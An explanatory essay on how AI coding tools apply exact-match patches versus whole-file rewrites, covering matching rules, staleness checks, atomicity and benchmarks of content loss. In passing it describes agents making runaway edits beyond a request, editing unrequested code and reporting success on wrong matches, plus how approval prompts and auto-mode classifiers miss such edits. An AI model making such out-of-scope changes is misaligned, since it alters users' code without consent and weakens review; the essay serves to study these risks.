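# Exact-match patches and autonomous agents in AI code editing: what each protects, what each costs

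## How language models change code, and who checks the change

Software developers now get much of their code from language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A model cannot edit a file itself, so a person or another program has to turn its output into a change in the code. The developer may paste the output into the file by hand, or a program may apply it after checking that it fits. Or the model may work for hours, changing many files and running the code, before anyone reviews the result. These arrangements differ in what a mistaken output can damage and in who can catch it.

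### The basic terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, averaging around four characters. Companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token, so having a model repeat a thousand unchanged lines to alter one adds expense as well as delay. The model's context is all the text it has to work from at a given moment, up to a maximum size: the request, the files it has read so far, and the results of its earlier steps. The context holds only copies of files, so if someone edits a file after the model has read it, the model keeps working from the old version until it reads the file again.

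The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It sends the model its context, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. A tool call is one such request, in a fixed form that the harness can process. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a page of documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, contains a small worked case. A user reports a syntax error in a file called primes.py. The model's first tool call asks to view the file, and the harness reads it from disk and returns the text with numbered lines. Line 19, which opens a loop, lacks its final colon. The model's second tool call gives the faulty line as the old text and the corrected line as the new text. The harness makes the replacement and reports that it replaced text at exactly one location, and the model then explains the fix to the user. The edit amounts to this:

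```diff
     primes = []
-    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
+    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
```

Such a listing, called a diff, shows the lines removed and added between two versions of a file. The line with the plus sign replaces the line with the minus sign. The first line, which has no sign, is unchanged and shows where the change belongs.

A patch describes a change to a file in a form that a program can apply, such as a diff. An exact-match patch gives old text and new text, and the program applies it only if it finds the old text in the file character for character, normally in one place. The main alternative is the whole-file rewrite, in which the model outputs the entire new file, including the unchanged parts. Both are edit formats, the forms in which a model must state a change so that a program can apply it.

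A commit is a set of changes saved in a project's history with a short description, usually using the program Git. Anyone on the project can later inspect or reverse it. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared version of the project. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, colleagues read the diff on the pull request's page and comment on it, and automatic tests often run there too, before someone accepts or rejects the change.

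### Two ways of working

In the first way of working, the developer asks for a change and the model answers with a patch. The harness searches the file for the text the patch would replace. If that text is missing or occurs more than once, the harness returns an error message and the model tries again. If the text occurs exactly once, the developer reads the diff and accepts or rejects it, often through an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow one action before the harness carries it out. The process then repeats for the next patch.

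Each change here passes two checks. The program checks only that the model is right about the existing text at that spot in the file. The reader judges whether the new text is any good and whether anyone wanted the change.

In the second way, the developer describes a task and leaves it to a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task complete. It might search the project for the relevant function, edit it, run the tests, read the error message, then edit and test again. The developer sees the result, perhaps as a pull request that changes a dozen files. During the run, tests check the code instead of a human reader. The agent sometimes writes these tests itself, and they catch only the mistakes they were written to catch.

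Exact-match patches are used both when a person reviews each edit and when an agent works autonomously. Anthropic built its own early coding agent around this kind of replacement, so the harness can still check the quoted old text against the file when nobody reviews the edits. But an agent that can run commands can also change files without this check, for example by deleting a directory or running a script that rewrites every file in it, because such commands need not quote any old text for the harness to compare.

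Many arrangements lie between the two. A developer can approve each edit, each commit, or only the pull request. The comparison depends on how much work accumulates before someone looks at it, and how much of it that person can realistically read.

### From diff to the unattended agent

Programmers were treating changes as separate from the files they modify decades before language models existed. Hunt and McIlroy (1976), in *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison*, described diff, a Bell Laboratories program that reports the smallest list of line changes needed to turn one file into another. They had in mind people checking successive versions of a document, so diff was an aid to reviewers from early on. Larry Wall, who had written a program for reading network news called rn, was frustrated that people did not install the corrections to it. Wall (1984), in *Announcing a program to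 make life easier!!!*, offered patch, which automatically applied a diff to another person's copy of a file. Patch was deliberately lenient, in that it tried to compensate for wrong line numbers and applied as much of a diff as it could even when the user had altered the original. According to GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for a present-day version, patch usually produces the right result even when it has to guess, but this is guaranteed only for an exact copy of the file that the diff came from. An exact-match patch removes most of the guessing by dropping this leniency.

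When chatbots began to write usable code at the end of 2022, developers copied a function into the chat window and pasted the answer back over the original, where they could easily overwrite too much or too little. Paul Gauthier's Aider, an open-source terminal program, automated this step in 2023. According to an early description, users could commit, compare and undo the model's changes "without copy/pasting". Context windows were tiny by present standards, at 8,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 4,000 for the cheaper GPT-3.5. Aider had GPT-3.5 send back whole files, and because the old and new copies both had to fit in the window, files could be only about 2,000 tokens long.

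Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* illustrates a shorter format for GPT-4 with a request to change a printed "hello" to "goodbye". The model quotes the line to be replaced under the heading ORIGINAL and gives the new line under UPDATED. It does not output the rest of the file, so it cannot garble that text. Later in 2023 Aider switched to what its changelog calls the "search/replace block", with the headings SEARCH and REPLACE. The same principle applied when Gauthier moved GPT-4 Turbo to ordinary diffs at the end of the year. As Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* explains, he instructed the model to leave out the line numbers, and the program treated each piece of the diff as a search and a replacement.

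Aider in this period kept the user closely involved. Its documentation advised breaking a large change into "bite sized steps" and guiding the model through them as one might guide a junior developer. Aider also committed every set of changes automatically, so one command could undo the last set. Automatic commits protect code differently from exact matching. They don't prevent a bad edit, but they make it easy to reverse if someone notices it.

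Exact-match replacement then moved into agents. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released its first text editor tool for Claude, which included a command to replace one string of text with another. Around the same time, the company described an agent it had built for SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. After trying several ways of specifying edits, Anthropic's engineers chose string replacement, which succeeds only if the old text occurs exactly once. They kept the rest of the harness minimal to leave as much control as possible with the model. The agent ran until the model signalled that it was finished or reached its 200,000-token context limit. Anthropic's published example took 12 steps, and some other tasks took more than 100. The agent thus combined a strict check on each edit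 with long runs that no person reviewed as they happened.

The first version of the tool also had a command for undoing an edit. Anthropic removed it in April 2025, and its documentation advises developers to make backup copies of files before the model edits them. Whoever builds the harness must now provide a way to undo edits or rely on Git.

Over 2025 and 2026, approval prompts became an obstacle to delegating long tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked the user before every file write and every command. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this cautious default prevented users from being able to "kick off a large task and walk away". Some developers turned the prompts off altogether, with an option whose name begins with "dangerously". Anthropic introduced auto mode as a compromise, in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe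 and risky, examines each tool call before it runs. Safe calls proceed. The harness blocks risky ones and steers the model towards another approach, alerting the user only if the model keeps attempting blocked actions. Anthropic's examples of risky actions are mass deletion of files, theft of sensitive data and malicious code. Those differ in kind from an edit that is merely wrong, or three times as large as the request called for, so there is little reason to expect such a classifier to stop one.

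### Coding agents in late 2026

GitHub's annual survey found that agents started more than 40 percent of the pull requests on the site in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). This share does not measure how closely anyone read the changes before accepting them.

Agent runs are getting longer, and people are starting more of them at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines use of Codex, the agent OpenAI released in April 2025. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than a tenth of users have three or more agents running simultaneously at some point in a given week. The share of individual users who submit at least one task that the researchers estimate would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly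 tenfold from the start of the year. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells Codex, but the direction of the trend is hard to doubt. Growth is steeper still inside the company. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, measures use by OpenAI's researchers at the prices outside customers pay.

The best evidence on what agents do between human messages is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges. On average, each user message led to around 10 agent actions and some 2,400 words of output, though some messages led to over 100 actions. Anthropic also had a model read the sessions and attribute decisions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 percent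 of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

Those are the decisions a person sees when reading a patch. In most of these sessions, then, the person had set the aim and left the content of the edits to the agent, though some may well have read the diffs afterwards. The people who knew their subject best delegated the most. Sessions that the model rated as expert averaged 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices. The sample probably understates how much happens unwatched, because Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity.

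A small patch changes only the passage it replaces, so a reader has three lines to check instead of the whole file. But a single wrong space can block a correct change, a second attempt uses more tokens, and a person who reads every diff has to stay while the model works. It is harder to say how well small patches protect against a runaway edit, a change that spreads beyond the request in one large edit or a chain of small ones, since every patch in such a chain can match the file perfectly.

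## How an exact-match patch is checked and applied

The basic check on an exact-match patch is to count how many times the old text occurs in the file. Anthropic's sample function for developers does this and makes the replacement in under twenty lines of Python. Tools in actual use add more conditions because files can change while a model is working and models often send several edits at once.

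### The matching algorithm

The pseudocode below extends Anthropic's sample. The first two conditions come from Claude Code's editing tool, as the blogger finisky describes it in *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*. Several tools, including Charmbracelet's open-source agent Crush, have the option to replace every occurrence.

An exact-match edit takes a file path, the old text, the new text, and a `replace_all` option that is off by default. The tool first checks whether the file has been read, and if it hasn't, returns the error "read the file first". It then compares the file on disk with the version last read. If the two differ, it returns the error "file has changed, read it again".

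    n = number of times old occurs in text
    if n == 0:
        return error "no match found"
    if n > 1 and not replace_all:
        return error "found n matches, add more context"

    text = text with old replaced by new
    write text to path
    last_read[path] = text
    return "replaced n occurrence(s)"
```

All four errors occur before the tool writes to the file, so a rejected patch leaves the file unchanged. Anthropic's suggested error message for duplicates includes the number of matches and a request for "more context to make a unique match". Its message for missing text contains only advice to check the text, so the model has to find the discrepancy itself, usually by rereading the file. According to OpenOxide's *Edit Formats*, a guide to how several coding agents apply changes, Aider's error for a diff that matches nothing is more detailed, with the lines Aider searched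 for and suggestions of similar ones nearby.

The update to `last_read` near the end lets a model edit the same file several times in a row. Without it, the harness would treat its own first edit as an outside change and reject the second.

Anthropic's sample compares characters, not words or lines. The old text can therefore begin or end in the middle of a line, and "return total" also matches the start of "return total_due". Spaces and indentation must match too. When the exact search finds nothing, many tools fall back on tolerant matching, which permits small differences in spacing or punctuation.

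Even after a perfect match, the substitution can go wrong. JavaScript's replace function treats some sequences that start with a dollar sign as instructions, so two dollar signs in the new text come out as one. *File Editing Engines Audit* (SamSaffron, 2026) compares the editing code of three agents and reports that Google's Gemini CLI guards against this by escaping the dollar signs first.

### A worked example

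Suppose a file contains these two functions, and a user asks the model to round the invoice total to two decimal places.

```python
def cart_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return total

def invoice_total(prices, tax):
    total = sum(prices) * (1 + tax)
    return total
```

The model first sends the shortest patch that expresses the change:

```
old:     return total
new:     return round(total, 2)
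```

The harness counts two occurrences and rejects the patch. Nothing in the old text indicates which function the model meant. The model then adds the line above:

```
old:     total = sum(prices) * (1 + tax)
         return total
new:     total = sum(prices) * (1 + tax)
         return round(total, 2)
```

These two lines occur together only once, so the harness makes the replacement. The neighbouring line must differ between the two functions. If both functions calculated the total the same way, the longer text would also match twice, and the model would also have to include the line above, which contains the function's name.

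The extra line appears in both halves of the patch, and the harness checks only the first copy. If the model left out the tax when copying the line into the new text, the patch would still apply and change a calculation that nobody asked to change. Longer anchors make it easier to find the right place but give the model more text to repeat correctly.

That trade may still be worth making. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on two kinds of patch. In the first, each anchor started from the change and grew by a line above and a line below until it was unique in the file. The second followed the same rule but always included at least three lines of context. On average across five sets of editing tasks, the model's first attempt succeeded 46 percent of the time with the minimal anchors and 54 percent with the longer ones. The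 model is small by present standards, and the gap may be narrower for larger models.

### Tools that do not insist on a single match

Sometimes the user wants every occurrence changed, and a replace-all option lets the model do this with one patch instead of one for each occurrence. But this may also change occurrences the model didn't account for. Gemini CLI lets the model specify the expected number of occurrences, as SamSaffron describes, and the harness can check this against the number it finds. If the model specifies three and the file contains five, the model gets an error instead of five replacements.

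Replacing all occurrences also works only if they are identical. In a transcript that Aider published, the user asks the model to send every error message printed in red through a different function. The calls that print these messages differ in wording and layout, so the model writes separate blocks for them.

Other tools take the first match. The instructions for an editing tool in the code editor Zed, *edit prompt*, require the search text to match the file character for character, but specify that a block replaces only the first occurrence. Aider's search/replace blocks follow the same rule. In the example above, the short patch would round the total in `cart_total`, the wrong function, and the tool would report success to the model.

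Codex, OpenAI's agent, behaves in much the same way. In its December 2025 source code, the program that applies patches searches forward from a starting point for the old lines and stops at the first match, without checking for others. The model can narrow the search with an optional marker, a line such as `def invoice_total(prices, tax):`, which the program finds first and searches from. After each match the search continues from that point, so the model has to list its changes in file order. If the lines for a second change are above those for the first, the program changes a later copy if there is one, and otherwise reports that it cannot find them.

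Counting is therefore the safer rule, though it rejects some patches that would have landed in the right place. Retrying after a rejection usually takes less work than finding an edit in the wrong function later.

### Reading the file first and checking that it is current

A model can write a patch for a file it has never opened by guessing the contents, or it can rely on a copy from much earlier in the conversation. Claude Code's editing tool rejects any edit to a file that the model has not read, and finisky reports that it also rejects edits when the model has read only part of the file. The stricter rule is useful because code further down the file may affect whether the edit makes sense. Finisky gives another reason, that old text taken from a partial view might not be unique, but counting the matches would catch that anyway.

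The staleness check compares the file with the version the model last read and stops the edit if anything differs, even a comment hundreds of lines away. Exact matching alone would catch changes to the lines the patch quotes, but not changes elsewhere in the file. When the staleness check stops an edit, the model has to read the file again, which uses more tokens but may reveal a change that matters.

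Agents detect these changes in different ways. OpenCode, an open-source agent, checks when the file was last modified, while Gemini CLI compares hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's full contents. SamSaffron found neither kind of check in Codex. Modification times are quick to read but are not always reliable. On Windows, cloud storage and antivirus programs often update them without altering the file, so Claude Code compares the contents before treating a file as changed.

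Claude Code runs the check twice if the user has to approve the edit. The first check comes before the approval prompt, so that nobody reviews an edit that is bound to fail. The user may take several minutes to answer, and a formatter or another agent could change the file in that time, so Claude Code checks again immediately before writing. A comment in the code, quoted by finisky, warns developers not to add any operation that would let other work run between this second check and the write.

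That precaution controls only what happens inside Claude Code, so another program could still save the file between the check and the write. OpenCode has a similar limit. It queues edits to the same file, but the queue doesn't include edits from other programs, such as a text editor. For ordinary work this risk is minor, because the gap between the check and the write is tiny compared with the minutes a user may spend on an approval prompt.

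### When one of several edits fails

If a model sends four edits and the third does not match, an atomic patch would apply none of them, even though the first two matched. Most of these tools are not atomic, or are atomic only within a single file.

Anthropic's text editor tool makes one replacement per call, so four edits take four calls. If the third fails, the first two are already on disk, and the harness can still carry out the fourth. A developer who wants either all of the edits applied or none of them has to add that behavior outside the tool, for instance by restoring backups after a failure.

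Aider receives several search/replace blocks in a single reply, but it also handles them one by one. It keeps those that match and sends the failures back to the model as the next message. Chimera's *Aider*, a description of the program by a project that imitates it, gives a limit of three rounds of automatic correction before control returns to the user. Zed's developers chose the same approach for their tool. In *assistant edit tool*, a revision of its error messages, they added the line "Do not re-send them!" about the blocks that had worked.

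The warning saves tokens and also helps prevent duplicate edits. Suppose a block finds `import os` and replaces it with `import os` followed by `import sys`. The old text is still in the file afterwards, so if the model sends the block again, it will match and add a second copy of the new line. In the rounding example, a repeated patch would fail harmlessly because the line it searches for is no longer in the file.

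OpenAI's program for Codex finds the place for every change in a file before it edits that file, and writes nothing to it if one of the places is missing. So if all four edits are in one file and the third fails, the program discards the first two as well. If it finds every place, it makes the replacements from the bottom of the file up, so that adding or removing lines does not shift the positions of the remaining replacements. Because the program searches the original file for every place, a later change cannot quote text that an earlier one introduces. Anthropic's tool allows this, because each call searches the file as the previous call left it.

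When a patch covers several files, the same program writes each file before starting on the next. If the third of four files fails, the first two stay changed, because the program has no code to restore them. OpenOxide calls the process "fully atomic" because the program reads the whole patch before writing anything, but that reading only catches badly formed instructions and doesn't check that the quoted lines exist in the files. Codex has a separate verification step that works out the proposed changes in advance and returns an error if it cannot. If the harness runs this step first, a missing anchor in the third file should stop the patch before any file changes. A full disk, or a file that changes after verification, could still leave the patch partly applied.

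OpenAI also offers developers a version of apply_patch for their own programs, in which each call creates, updates or deletes one file. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* documentation leaves the developer to choose between undoing everything after a failure and accepting success or failure file by file. Either way, the harness reports each operation to the model as completed or failed.

A patch tool can apply changes across several files so that either all of them take effect or none do. The source code notes for *claudette 0.9.0*, a small open-source agent, describe a tool that tests every change in every file before rewriting any file. If any change fails the test, the tool leaves all the files as they were and reports on each change. A trial mode runs the test without rewriting the files.

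Which behaviour is better depends on whether the edits rely on each other. Four spelling corrections are independent, so discarding three good ones because the fourth failed would waste work. But if the edits rename a function, and the first changes the name in its definition while the third fails to change it in another file that calls it, the program will break when it reaches that call. An agent that receives the error will normally fix this on its next attempt, but until then anyone who runs the code, or another agent working on the same files, gets the broken version.

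Some tools use "atomic" in a narrower sense, to describe how a single file is written. Anthropic's sample opens the file for writing, which empties it, and then writes the new contents. A crash between those steps would lose the file's contents. *Codex Patcher*, an editing library for the Rust programming language, avoids this by writing the new version to a temporary file and then giving it the original's name. The file on disk is then either the old version or the new one, but this doesn't ensure that a group of four edits is applied in full or not at all.

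### The formal definition and compare-and-swap

Cheng and colleagues define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes two versions of some code and produces a description of the change between them. Patch takes the first version and the description, and produces the second. If C is the original code and C′ is the new version, the two functions must satisfy

Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

Applying the description of a change to the original must reproduce the new version exactly. A whole-file rewrite meets this condition trivially, because the description is the new file, which Patch can return without using the original.

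An exact-match patch treats the original file as p + a + s, where a is the anchor, p is the text before it, and s is the text after it. The patch specifies a pair (a, b), where b is the new text, and applying it gives p + b + s. This works only if a occurs exactly once in the file. If it occurs twice, there are two ways to split the file, and the pair does not determine which one to use. In the patching procedure that Cheng and colleagues built, a patch therefore fails if a has no matches or more than one.

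The equation describes the patch format, but a model does not use it to write a patch. Cheng and colleagues could calculate Diff for their training examples because they had both versions of the code. When a model edits a real file, the new version does not exist yet, so the model writes the pair (a, b) directly and the harness has no C′ to compare the result with.

The file may also have changed to p′ + a + s′ since the model read it. If the tool has no staleness check and the anchor is still unique, the patch produces p′ + b + s′. This keeps the changes in p′ and s′, whereas a whole-file rewrite based on the old copy would erase them.

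Software that does several things at once has long had a similar problem. Two parts of a program may read the same number from memory, calculate new values and write them back, so that the second write erases the first. Many processors prevent this with an instruction called compare-and-swap. It takes a memory address, the value the program expects to find there and a new value, and stores the new value only if the address still holds the expected one. Otherwise, the program reads the current value and tries again.

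antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, calls editing with old and new text a "CAS (check and set)" operation, and gives two reasons for it. The user may be editing the same file or have switched to another version of the project, and the model may simply have imagined that a line had certain contents. The second reason has no real counterpart in ordinary concurrent programming, where a program does read the value before it acts on it. For a language model, the check covers both a file that has changed and a memory that was never right.

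An exact-match patch differs from compare-and-swap in two ways. Compare-and-swap uses a memory address, which refers to one place, and a separate expected value. A patch uses its old text as both, and because passages of code often repeat, the harness also has to count the matches. The processor compares and writes in one indivisible step, while a harness leaves a small gap between checking a file and saving it.

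### What a successful match proves

If a tool searches for the exact text and counts occurrences, a successful match shows that the anchor was in the file at the moment of the check and occurred there only once. A tool that accepts the first match doesn't establish that the anchor is unique. Either check covers only the file named in the patch, so a match in an outdated copy of the right file also passes.

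A match leaves these matters open:

- Whether the new text is right. The harness would accept `return round(totl, 2)` as readily as the correct spelling. Anthropic suggests a syntax check after each edit, but Python's syntax check passes this line too, because a misspelled name is an error only when the code runs. OpenCode asks a language server, a program that analyses code as a developer types, for errors after every edit and returns up to 20 of them to the model. That has a better chance of catching the misspelling.
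- Whether anyone wanted the change. A patch that also rounded the total in `cart_total` would match perfectly well once it quoted enough context.
- Whether the edit is small. The rule sets no upper limit on either half of the patch. A model can quote 500 lines correctly and replace them all, or replace one line with 400. When Cheng and colleagues built anchors from whole blocks of code, their procedure could in extreme cases expand an anchor to the entire file.
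- Whether code elsewhere still fits. `invoice_total` expects the tax as a fraction, such as 0.2. If a colleague changes the code that calls it to pass 20 instead, the two quoted lines remain the same and the patch applies, but the rounded invoice is wrong. A staleness check would stop the edit if the colleague's change was in the same file. If it was in another file, neither check would detect it.

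## Protecting the text the model was not asked to change

A model that changes one line of a 500-line file by rewriting the whole file must also output the other 499 lines. It predicts these lines token by token instead of copying them from the old file. They usually match the original because the original is in the model's context, but the model may leave out a comment, "fix" a deliberately odd constant, or shorten a long list. The harness receives only the finished file, so it can't distinguish these mistakes from changes the user wanted.

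With an exact-match patch, the model cannot make such a slip outside the passage it replaces. When p + a + s becomes p + b + s, the harness reads p and s, the text on either side of the anchor, from the disk, and the model never outputs them. As long as the harness writes them back unaltered, the edit leaves them unchanged, however weak the model is. The model can still make a slip in any context it repeats in b, like the tax calculation in the invoice example.

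Some rough arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a model miscopies each token with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the chance that k edits leave all the copied text intact is

(1 − ε)^(nk)

where n is the number of unchanged tokens the model reproduces in each edit. Suppose ε is one in 100,000. With a 10,000-token file, a single rewrite leaves everything intact about 90 percent of the time, but ten rewrites in a row do so only 37 percent of the time. Ten patches that each repeat 50 tokens of context leave the text intact 99.5 percent of the time. This error rate is only an illustration, and real errors tend to come in clumps, but the formula gives a reason to expect more trouble with long files and long sessions.

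A rewrite based on an outdated copy erases any changes made since that copy was taken, even if the model reproduces the copy perfectly. *RevGuard* (2026), a paper on document editing by agents, describes a case in which a co-author's revision disappears this way. The commit still compiles and contains the change the user requested, so the loss is easy to miss.

### DELEGATE-52

The main evidence on how much text models damage in practice comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026. It tests whether a document is still intact after many edits. To avoid paying experts to write the correct result of each edit, the researchers paired every instruction with one that reverses it. For example, one instruction might split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, and the reverse instruction would merge them again in the original order.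 A model that carries out both perfectly ends up with the document it started from.

The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including Python code, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of instructions, and some related files that the task doesn't require. The researchers ran 19 models through ten round trips each, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a new session in which the model saw the current document but not the earlier interactions, and nobody corrected errors between them. A separate program for each domain then compared the result with the original. It ignored most formatting differences but lowered the score for errors such as a missing or altered ledger entry.

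The table gives the scores of three of the strongest models, in percent. The last column is the score each would have reached if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | After 20, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |

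These three models lost an average of 25 percent of the content, which is a lot, but less than you would expect from their first round trips. If Gemini had kept 96.8 percent of the remaining content in each of the ten round trips, it would have finished with 72.2 percent (0.968¹⁰). Its actual score was almost nine points higher, and the gap was wider for the other two.

Repetition is probably part of the explanation. With only five to ten pairs per environment, ten round trips often include the same edit twice, and an edit seems to do less damage to a document that has already been through it. In a test on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 finished at 87 percent when it repeated a single pair ten times, compared with 67 percent when it cycled through different pairs. The losses slowed but did not stop. In a longer experiment, GPT 5.4 was below 60 percent after 100 interactions.

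Most documents also declined less steadily than the averages suggest. Models often completed a round trip almost perfectly and then lost a large part of the document in the next one. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for more than 80 percent of the total loss. About half of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs had no drop that large in 20 interactions. The arithmetic above, which is based on independent one-token errors, is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical failure.

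Weaker models mostly deleted content. With Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, deletion explained only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Wrong content is harder to notice than missing content. A person might notice that a file has shrunk by a third, but can easily miss a few altered figures in a file of the right length.

Scores were lower on longer documents, as expected from the copying argument. The researchers cut the same documents to different lengths and gave GPT 5.4 the same instructions for each version. After 20 interactions, it scored 91 percent on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 percent on documents of 10,000. This comparison doesn't isolate copying errors, because a longer ledger also has more entries to sort and classify.

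Python was the main exception, and most models were nearly lossless on it. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, puts the average loss at less than 1 percent. The researchers found that models generally do better on structured, repetitive text than on natural prose, and they suggest that training favours domains where a program can check the answer. This result matters more than the 25 percent average when choosing an edit format for code, because it suggests that a strong model can rewrite a Python file of a few thousand tokens many times with little damage.

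But software projects also contain configuration files, data and documentation. On single round trips with GPT 5.2, the benchmark's code and configuration category averaged 95.6 percent, while everyday documents such as calendars averaged 89.9 percent. Rewriting a README file in full may well be riskier for an agent than rewriting the program it describes.

### Whether a replacement tool would have helped

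In the main experiment, the models had to output complete documents, so the results apply to rewriting, not patches. The researchers also tested four OpenAI models with tools, and all four did worse with them than without them. Scores fell by about six points on average. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3 percent, and the older GPT 4.1 dropped from 49.5 to 40.4 percent. If this result held for coding agents in general, it would be evidence against the idea that better editing tools protect a document.

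Programmers who discussed the paper online objected to the choice of tools. The harness let a model read, write and delete files, run Python code and declare the task finished, but it had no dedicated tool for replacing one string with another. The write tool required the model to output the entire file, so using it to make an edit was a whole-file rewrite with an extra step. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that Claude and Codex both have dedicated editing tools.

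The researchers largely accept this. Microsoft calls the harness "simplified" and warns against treating it as representative of production systems, which can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. Microsoft gives no measurements of this reduction.

The objection is correct that the experiment provides little evidence about exact-match patches, but it is less clear that patches would have prevented the low scores. The models could already replace a string with one line of Python. GPT 5.4 divided its runs almost evenly between running code and writing files directly. It produced about 40 percent fewer output tokens with tools than without, so it was presumably copying less text, yet it lost slightly more content. Some of the errors must have been in how it carried out the edits, for example in a script that sorted entries into the wrong category.

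The DELEGATE-52 tasks are a further difficulty because they require edits that transform existing content, and many reorganise a whole document. To sort a ledger by date using patches, a model would need to quote and replace nearly every line, so p and s would be almost empty and the guarantee would cover almost nothing. A command that moves lines without the model repeating them would be more useful there. Patches offer the most protection when someone wants a small correction in a long file, and the researchers did not design DELEGATE-52 around such requests.

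Nobody seems to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 with a replace-string tool. A fair rerun would need newer models, because scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. GPT 4o scored 14.7 percent, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o, scored 71.5 percent. The rerun should probably also give each model the edit tool it was trained on, since OpenAI has said it trains its models to use apply_patch.

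*WordInferBench* (2026), a benchmark from November, does use real coding agents. Its six systems include Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and each chooses how to edit a Word document. The scoring is also stricter than an average, because an output passes the preservation check only if the evaluator detects no difference outside the target in the content and formatting it examines. That is closer to what a patch guarantees. But the benchmark doesn't test exact-match patches either, because a Word file is a compressed archive that an agent can't edit directly with ordinary string replacement.

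### The cost of regenerating one more line

*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the preservation argument more directly, by keeping the model and the task the same and varying only how much correct text the model has to reproduce. It uses a diffusion language model. Most language models write from beginning to end, but a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides. The researchers can therefore keep most of a file unchanged and have the model fill in only the regions they choose.

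They used CanItEdit, a set of 105 Python editing problems with two versions of the instructions for each. Of the resulting 210 tasks, 142 required changes in more than one place. The researchers marked the exact regions that needed to change, and let the model see the original code while it filled them in. It solved 25.4 percent of the 142 tasks, as judged by hidden tests. Then they altered the regions:

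| Regions the model had to fill | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Exactly the lines that needed changing | 25.4 |
| The same, plus one unneeded region | 20.4 |
| The same, plus two unneeded regions | 8.5 |
| Every region wider by one line on each side | 7.7 |
| One required region left out | 6.3 |

Leaving out a required region was bound to hurt, because the model then had no way to make that change. More surprisingly, widening the regions reduced the number of solved tasks from 36 to 11, which is almost as bad as leaving out a required region. The model could still make every necessary change, and it only had to reproduce the extra lines, which were already correct and visible to it.

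Tao and colleagues also compared complete edit formats, with the model deciding where to make changes. Search-and-replace, which required a unique exact match as Anthropic's tool does, solved 23.3 percent of all 210 tasks, even though only about three quarters of its patches could be applied. Whole-file rewriting solved 11.4 percent. Rewriting produced code with syntax errors in 23.8 percent of cases, against 5.7 percent for search-and-replace.

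These numbers may not apply to the models most developers use. The researchers trained the versions for the two formats somewhat differently, and they warn against reading the scores as a causal ranking. The model that filled the regions was trained on tightly drawn ones, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliarity with wider ones. It was also weak at programming by current standards, failing three quarters of the tasks even when given the right locations. A model that hardly ever loses anything in a Python file would presumably cope with an extra line. The experiment does support the direction of the effect, and more cleanly than DELEGATE-52 does, because the requested change stayed the same while the amount of copying grew.

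A preservation score means little unless the requested change was also made. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, search-and-replace kept 97.5 percent of the text outside the intended changes across 64 edits to sentences from Wikipedia. But only 10.9 percent of the patches applied, so most of the sentences were intact because they had not been edited.

### Catching the damage afterwards

Someone who prefers whole-file rewrites can argue that an ordinary review would catch the errors a patch prevents. The harness can run diff on the old and new files to show every line that changed, including those the model changed by accident, and Git can restore the old version. For a short file and a careful reader, that may be true.

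Automatic checks are a weaker safeguard. Compilers and most tests don't detect a deleted comment. The problem is worse in prose. *PatchWrite* (2026), which applies small bounded edits to scientific manuscripts, warns that a section compiling doesn't prove the rest of the paper stayed the same. Its system accepts an edit only if the document still compiles and passes a check on the evidence it cites, and otherwise restores the last good version. The trial was small, with short articles and a single model.

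A reviewer can also notice an accidental change and still approve it. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested this with language models as reviewers. Each model judged the same altered wording twice, once as a bare edit and once within a broader rewrite of the passage. The models wrongly approved the alteration more often in the rewrites, by 23 percentage points for GLM and 60 for DeepSeek. No complete pair showed the reverse, with the alteration approved on its own but rejected in the rewrite. One edit changed "often" to "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this edit on its own but approved it within the rewrite, where it noted the change and called it minor.

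A checklist helped a great deal. With it, three of the four models approved at most one altered passage each, though Gemma still approved 19 out of 80. The passages were prose and the judges were models, so the figures may not hold for people reading code. They still count against the argument that a diff makes rewrites safe, because the more a model changes on purpose, the harder an accidental change is to spot.

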